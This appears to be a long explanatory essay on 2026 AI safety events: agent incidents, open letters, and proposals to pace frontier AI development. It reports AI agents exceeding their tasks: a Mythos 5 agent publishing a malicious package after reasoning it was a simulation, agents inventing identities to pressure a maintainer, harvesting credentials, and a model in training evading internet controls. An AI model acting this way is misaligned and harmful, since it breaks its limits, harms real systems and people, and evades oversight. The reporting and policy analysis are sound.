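Anthropic's three models had some reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise, since their instructions described a simulation, but they reacted differently to evidence that the companies were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, concluded that it was in a simulation after all, and published the package, which then ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic suggests cautiously that more advanced models may behave better, but three isolated cases can't establish that, and the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was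 also very capable.

In AISI's most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

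Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of AISI's 43 runs with that model, or about one in five. In Anthropic's review, only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. The tests were too different for a fair comparison, but the gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test setup. AISI's nine runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts left behind by an earlier one. None of these figures measures how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

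### How far the incidents support the warnings

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe of the attack on Hugging Face, because the company reported it to the police before knowing who was responsible. AISI also has no product to advertise, which is another reason to doubt the suspicion.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offered a better objection in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She thought that talk of AI "going rogue" hid the human decisions behind the incidents. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar point in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), where he calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

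Mitchell is right that people built agents to break into computers, gave them impossible problems and didn't watch them. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Her explanation fits less well where an agent reasoned that an attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that the same thing was happening at several companies. These companies stand to gain billions of dollars from models that stay within their instructions, he said, "and they still can't do it". The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

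The attack on Hugging Face also matches part of the argument from instrumental convergence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had given them a dangerous goal. Yet some stopped working on their own problems to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is roughly what the theory predicts of a system pursuing almost any goal.

The theory also predicts that such systems will resist being switched off, but the incidents offer little support for this. The agents' activity fell sharply after many of their test runs ended on 12 July. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere or pursued a goal of its own. Human extinction would require systems powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop them. The incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of agents for days without noticing, which is serious, but they don't show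 how such a failure would lead to extinction.

The absence of safeguards is a weaker defence than it may seem. OpenAI found that using the same set-up as in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But developers have to test models without safeguards to learn what the models can do. They also use new models internally before releasing them, and people who fear that AI will speed up its own development worry most about that period. OpenAI expects models that anyone can download to become similarly capable soon, and their users could leave the safeguards out.

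The incidents support fairly mild limits on AI development. OpenAI estimates that its late-August monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the failure common to all the cases was a lack of monitoring. A halt to training that spring would also have prevented the attack, because OpenAI trained the main model responsible in May and June, but compulsory monitoring and better isolation might have prevented it with much less disruption. The incidents do weaken the case for relying only on rules about releasing models, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

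### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* is mainly concerned with AI that improves AI. It says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that development might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. It does not mention the attack on Hugging Face, which The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) considers almost certainly the main catalyst for the letter. The timing makes this plausible, but Anthropic had already made much the same argument in June. It said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

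The evidence for this claim was less direct than the evidence about agents. Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, but writing code is only one part of research, and a company can automate it while people still decide what to try. The signatories were accordingly cautious, saying that there was "a real risk" of losing control, that society "may need" more time, and that it was hard to predict how much automation would speed things up.

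They also limited their request to tools, leaving the decision about using them for later. Such a tool might track AI chips, as Barnett proposed, though the signatories did not name any specific tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

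Some signatories would have gone further. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that preparing for both was prudent. Ball and Carroll could sign the same text because it committed them only to preparing for such measures.

### Who signed, and what their employers said

The list included unusually senior people, among them Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Willison reports that by 2 August it had grown to 1,324 names, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

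Most employees did not sign, however. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi quotes a first-day count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Staff (rounded) | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,600 | 546 | about 1 in 10 |
| OpenAI | 10,500 | 350 | about 1 in 30 |
| Google DeepMind | 10,200 | 199 | about 1 in 50 |

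The staff figures are rough, and people who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it. Still, nearly half of the signatories came from Anthropic, whose management already supported the idea, so the list makes concern look more evenly spread across the industry than it was.

Anthropic endorsed the statement on the day it came out. OpenAI said that AI progress might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely, as Metz and Ghaffary report. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows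 for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

Two of the main employers supported the signatories and one had influenced the text, which makes the statement weaker evidence of a revolt by worried staff. It is stronger evidence against the view that only outsiders and campaigners feared losing control of AI, because the signatories knew a good deal about unreleased systems and many would lose money in a slowdown.

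### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Four months earlier, a different coalition had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. None of the more than 40 organisations it lists develops frontier models.

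The declaration's stated purpose, to keep humans in charge of AI, is much broader than the employees' request for tools to control the pace of one kind of development. A teachers' union and a group that wants a treaty to pause training may interpret that purpose quite differently. The declaration shows that unease about AI had spread to unions, churches and family groups across the political spectrum, but their support is weak evidence of whether AI research is close to running itself. The employees were better placed to judge that, though they represented a much narrower part of society.

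### A call to slow down?

Many journalists overstated the employees' request, though they generally wrote of slowing AI, not stopping it. Gold began a report for CNN by saying that staff had urged the US government "to slow the pace" of AI. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, made the same claim, but the article explained that the signatories wanted tools for use "if necessary". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* was more accurate, because the signatories requested a way to slow AI. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* described the request neutrally, and Nolan stated outright that nobody was asking any company to slow down yet.

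The word "pace" probably contributed to the confusion. Zvi, who supported the statement, liked the word because people who disliked "pause" or "shutdown" could accept it. Nate Soares called it a weasel word. He thought the statement as a whole was progress but far too soft. He objected that it opened by calling a good outcome "not guaranteed" when many experts saw a substantial chance that AI would destroy civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. His comparison supports a halt, but a clearer demand for one would have lost many of the signatures that made the statement newsworthy.

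Other critics objected that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, summed up the request as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". The signatories had answered this in advance by pointing to the competitive pressure on every company and country. Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months suggests the pressure is real. The AI Daily Brief made a more convincing version of the complaint, arguing that founders and chief scientists could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition without waiting for Washington. John Schulman, who signed, also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

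Adam Thierer, who had earlier called fears about AI a technopanic, thought it outrageous for the leading companies to ask for worldwide constraints on a whole industry. According to The AI Daily Brief, he predicted that the constraints would leave America more vulnerable without restraining China. Others suspected regulatory capture, although a limit on frontier development would affect the signatories' own employers first. A badly designed limit could still protect whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect.

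The objection about China is more serious. The day before the statement appeared, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", and an agreement did not seem near. But Thierer was criticising a binding limit that the signatories had not requested. They wanted, among other things, a way for each country to check what the other was doing, without which neither government could safely agree to slow down.

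Some of the companies' other lobbying made their support for pacing less convincing. Days earlier, OpenAI had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and most other large technology companies in a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it. A company could support both open models and the ability to slow down without contradicting itself, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies, so each powerful open release would reduce what a later slowdown could control.

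## September to December 2026: company heads ask for a slower pace

In September the heads of several AI companies said AI development should slow down now, whereas the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had wanted governments to be able to slow it later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed proposal. Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed on the need for a slower pace but appeared to differ on what to do about it.

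### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. In posts on X he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views.

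Coxon was right that some of his colleagues were afraid. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Three days after Coxon resigned, Joe Benton wrote that he too had left Anthropic, where he had worked on a safety team, and that humanity might not survive the transition to advanced AI. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes him as saying his colleagues felt that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might help cause enormous harm if they carried on.

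Coxon offered less evidence about the danger itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* points out that he released no internal documents and described no specific way AI would kill people. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. This is hard to reconcile with his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible.

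He told CNN that existing models posed no risk of extinction. He feared a later system that would improve itself faster than people could supervise it. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time". People who expect AI to become dangerous soon are probably more likely to work at Anthropic, so agreement among its staff is weak evidence for the date.

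Coxon's warning is hard to dismiss as advertising, because he left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He also said that executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, it is the opposite of what one would expect from people who exaggerate the danger to sell a product.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds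 of billions of dollars in damage.

Some independent evidence supports the first reason. At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Business Standard describes an example from October, in which Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits by repeatedly revising its own work, with no human input between rounds. However, a program scored each circuit, and progress may be slower in research where nobody can write such a program.

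Amodei presented the botnet as a future risk. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could cooperate to hack a company, but it was far smaller in scale than an attack on the whole internet. Even the shortest timeframe he gave would not end until March 2027.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside experts the same kind of access as its employees, including desks, badges and laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
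2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They might need government permission, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

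Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If AI progressed at half speed for two years, people would get its benefits about one year late. On the assumption that each year of delay loses 2 per cent of what is at stake, the slower pace would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. For somebody who puts that risk at 10 per cent, pacing would have to remove more than a fifth of it. That seems possible if researchers use the time well, but Amodei gave no estimate of his own.

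Amodei also argued that the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense" because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research, and Nora Belrose made a similar one in 2023. But the pause letter's signatories also wanted time to set up regulators, outside audits and tracking of computing power, none of which required a more capable model. By 2026 Amodei was himself asking for outside checks and government oversight, which might already have existed if governments had started in 2023.

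### What the other companies agreed to

Altman wrote the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. He later said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has significant costs, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules and for international work on deciding when development should "slow or stop".

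Musk also endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model responsible. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

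### Is the danger real?

President Trump said on 13 September that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the safety fears "made up".

A sceptic can make a better case than either of them did. The summer's incidents hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledged. Developers had told the agents to hack and had switched off or weakened their safeguards. Even Coxon and Hubinger agreed that existing models could not wipe out humanity. Warnings of worse harm are forecasts, and forecasts about AI have often been wrong.

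These are reasons to doubt that a catastrophe is near, but not to call the fears made up. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Nvidia had just agreed to buy Hugging Face for US$12.9 billion, so Huang could easily have asked its staff about the break-in.

Huang also suggested that AI companies were stressing security because they planned to sell security products. But Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so it would probably lose sales in a slowdown. Both sides may therefore have commercial motives, but those motives do not help anyone estimate the risk.

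### The charge of forming a cartel

David Sacks, who was still advising Trump on technology, asked why companies needed the government's help to slow down. According to Huang and Isaac, he thought the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. Senator John Cornyn likewise said developers were free to slow down but added that their competitors would not, which is the companies' own reason for wanting rules that apply to everyone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work without a law, so Sacks's argument is weaker than it would be if they had refused to do anything until one passed.

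Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name", because the largest companies wanted competition rules relaxed so that they could set standards for everybody else. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are doing much of what antitrust law is meant to prevent, and this harms their customers. Amodei conceded that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The objection would be much weaker if a public body set the limits and smaller companies had a say.

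Sellers of closed models could also gain if the rules kept out open-weight ones. Tom's Hardware found that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies, were Chinese and open-weight. It treated the idea that American companies were trying to exclude them as speculation.

Some critics also thought that METR, which Amodei had named as an example of an evaluator, and Redwood Research were too close to Anthropic. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said that regulators "can't be anyone they know". METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up was awkward for a company that had just called for a slowdown, so METR does not seem to have protected it. Still, a company should not choose its own inspectors, and a law could assign them instead.

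Some people suspected a coordinated campaign because, within five days, Coxon resigned, OpenAI called for national rules, Benton announced his departure, and Amodei and Altman called for pacing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the suspicion that Coxon's resignation was orchestrated but considers it irrelevant. According to Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and was working with Anthropic and Google, so the companies were probably in contact. But detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack had appeared on 26 August, which is a simpler explanation for why so many people spoke up in early September. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is very unlikely to have planned for an employee to accuse it of gambling with people's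 lives.

Well-known investors and executives, several of whom had advised the Trump administration, were just as quick to criticise Amodei, doing so within hours. They already disliked regulation, and many had money at stake in fast development, so they did not need anyone to organise them either.

### China's suspicion

Chinese officials called the American warnings "fearmongering". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, wrote that the aim was to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from the rules for governing AI.

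Amodei's plan gives Beijing a reason to think so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted American companies to slow down without letting China overtake them, and that he supported tighter restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In November he endorsed three export bills, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and another would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad. OpenAI also supported the bills.

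The restrictions could help the United States slow down alone, because a larger lead leaves more time before China catches up. But they could make a joint slowdown harder, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind is more reluctant to pause. A government that wants China to agree to a slowdown would therefore have to offer something in return, such as access to safety research or to the benefits of AI.

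The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised. Xi Jinping had said earlier that AI must always remain under human control. Neither government has agreed to slow its companies down.

### Is pacing too little?

Other critics thought the companies were asking for too little. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for heavy prison sentences for people who develop superintelligence. Hubinger's admission strengthens their case. If a company has no plan for controlling superintelligence, and one of its senior researchers puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10 per cent, it is hard to see why the company should approach superintelligence at any speed.

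Amodei replied to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

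In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi pointed out that Amodei's argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, and asked him to say whether he would want one that included everybody. Zvi also complained that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if it wasn't. The second complaint is more serious. Amodei's case depends on this belief, which he hardly defends, because the benefits of superintelligence are no reason to build it if it can't be made safe.

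But supporters of a halt still have no way to check that every country has stopped, whereas a company can start testing its models for longer immediately. Pacing is a sensible first step even for people who think it will not be enough, provided that it does not become an excuse for never going further.

### What the companies held back

Both companies had begun to delay work before Amodei wrote his first essay. The table lists the main pauses and delays of 2026, using the companies' own announcements for all but two. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the delay of Mythos, based on a post by Amodei, and the Wall Street Journal reported the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

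| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Until June |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
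| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September after another escape, in which a model in training got round controls on its internet access. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions in internal tests. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, even though Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

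In 2023 no leading company announced a pause, and many people doubted that one ever would while its rivals carried on. Events in 2026 showed that companies will stop some work on their own, at least for a few weeks and usually after something has gone wrong. No training pause of known length lasted long enough for a rival several months behind to catch up.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much the delays hurt their competitive position. OpenAI reported "a real competitive cost" from its September pause but gave no figure. Amodei thought that holding back Mythos had probably used up much of a several-month lead. He described six weeks as "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

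The six-week delay still looks small beside METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. A company that improves its models twice as fast as a year earlier, but loses six weeks of the year, still moves almost 1.8 times as fast as before. The delay slowed Anthropic by less than that, because its smaller research projects continued. Anthropic is therefore moving more slowly than it could have, which is how Altman defined pacing, but still faster than the year before.

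Google did even less to slow down. Hassabis agreed in September that a slower pace was needed, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both opposed a slowdown, could sign because these measures do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The accord may still be useful, since an auditor could report whether a company keeps the promises it makes later.

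### Amodei asks for a power to halt

Sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections, together with public worry about AI, made a federal safety law more likely, The Business Times reported. Amodei's second essay appeared a few weeks later, and 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In June he had already asked for mandatory testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He now listed five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

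- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** A government agency or a licensed outside body would test models. The authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
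- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised voluntarily would become compulsory.
- **A waiting period.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities.

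States could add stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for careless harm.

This is a conditional request for limits, and a much stronger one than Anthropic had supported before. In 2024 the company asked for changes to SB 1047 that would limit California's power to act before any harm was done. Under Amodei's principles, officials could step in before a company had trained the model.

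The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. A 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year, however quickly it worked, and a 60-day wait would limit it to six. The wait would make little difference while a new generation takes many months anyway, but a great deal if AI could one day build its successor in a week. Because it would be a light burden unless that happened, it is a proportionate precaution against a danger whose likelihood nobody knows.

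Anthropic began with a trial wait of 14 days between generations, which would allow up to 26 a year. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety research. Two weeks is also short compared with the months it can take to find out what a frontier model can do.

### Altman and Brockman propose a ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. It argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still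 monitor what the model is doing.

To measure capability, they suggested perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the average probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next)

The average here is a geometric mean. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that gives it 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10.

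A single number like this is attractive because a company can calculate it early, before it knows what a model can do, but it has serious weaknesses. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether agents will cooperate to break into a company. And because language models already predict text better than people do, it is unclear how perplexity could be used to compare a model with people.

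Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman conceding that the proposal was "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a great deal. He and Brockman wanted the companies to agree on shared standards, whereas Amodei wanted a law. Amodei's approach seems more likely to work, given how unevenly the companies behaved in the autumn.

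The essay is nevertheless a marked change. Altman did not sign the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A year later, he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control, and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But the prohibition would stop everyone from developing superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied, while OpenAI would carry on until it reached a threshold.

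### Can anyone check?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He said that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about the officials who would be able to switch it off, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies. Amodei did call for clear procedures, and a law could reduce these dangers by setting clear criteria, allowing appeals and ending the powers on a fixed date unless legislators renew them.

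Tech Trenches doubted that the delay was real, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the documents for its share sale, filed on 26 October, so the delay was not new on 30 November. The earlier filing makes the announcement look more like publicity, but it also makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal action for lying to investors in such documents. Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably moved something.

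Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. They had fallen the week before, and funds that follow the MSCI indexes had to buy them that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the warning was good for business, though some critics might take it that way.

Anthropic reassigned staff as well as changing its schedule. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had switched from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, that more than 100 others were to follow, and that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These figures also come from Anthropic.

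Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, since they could see the training schedule themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised them employee-like access, but Zvi wrote on 2 December that neither was fully providing it, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. He also feared that a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep another for its real decisions, as he said Anthropic had already done under California's SB 53.
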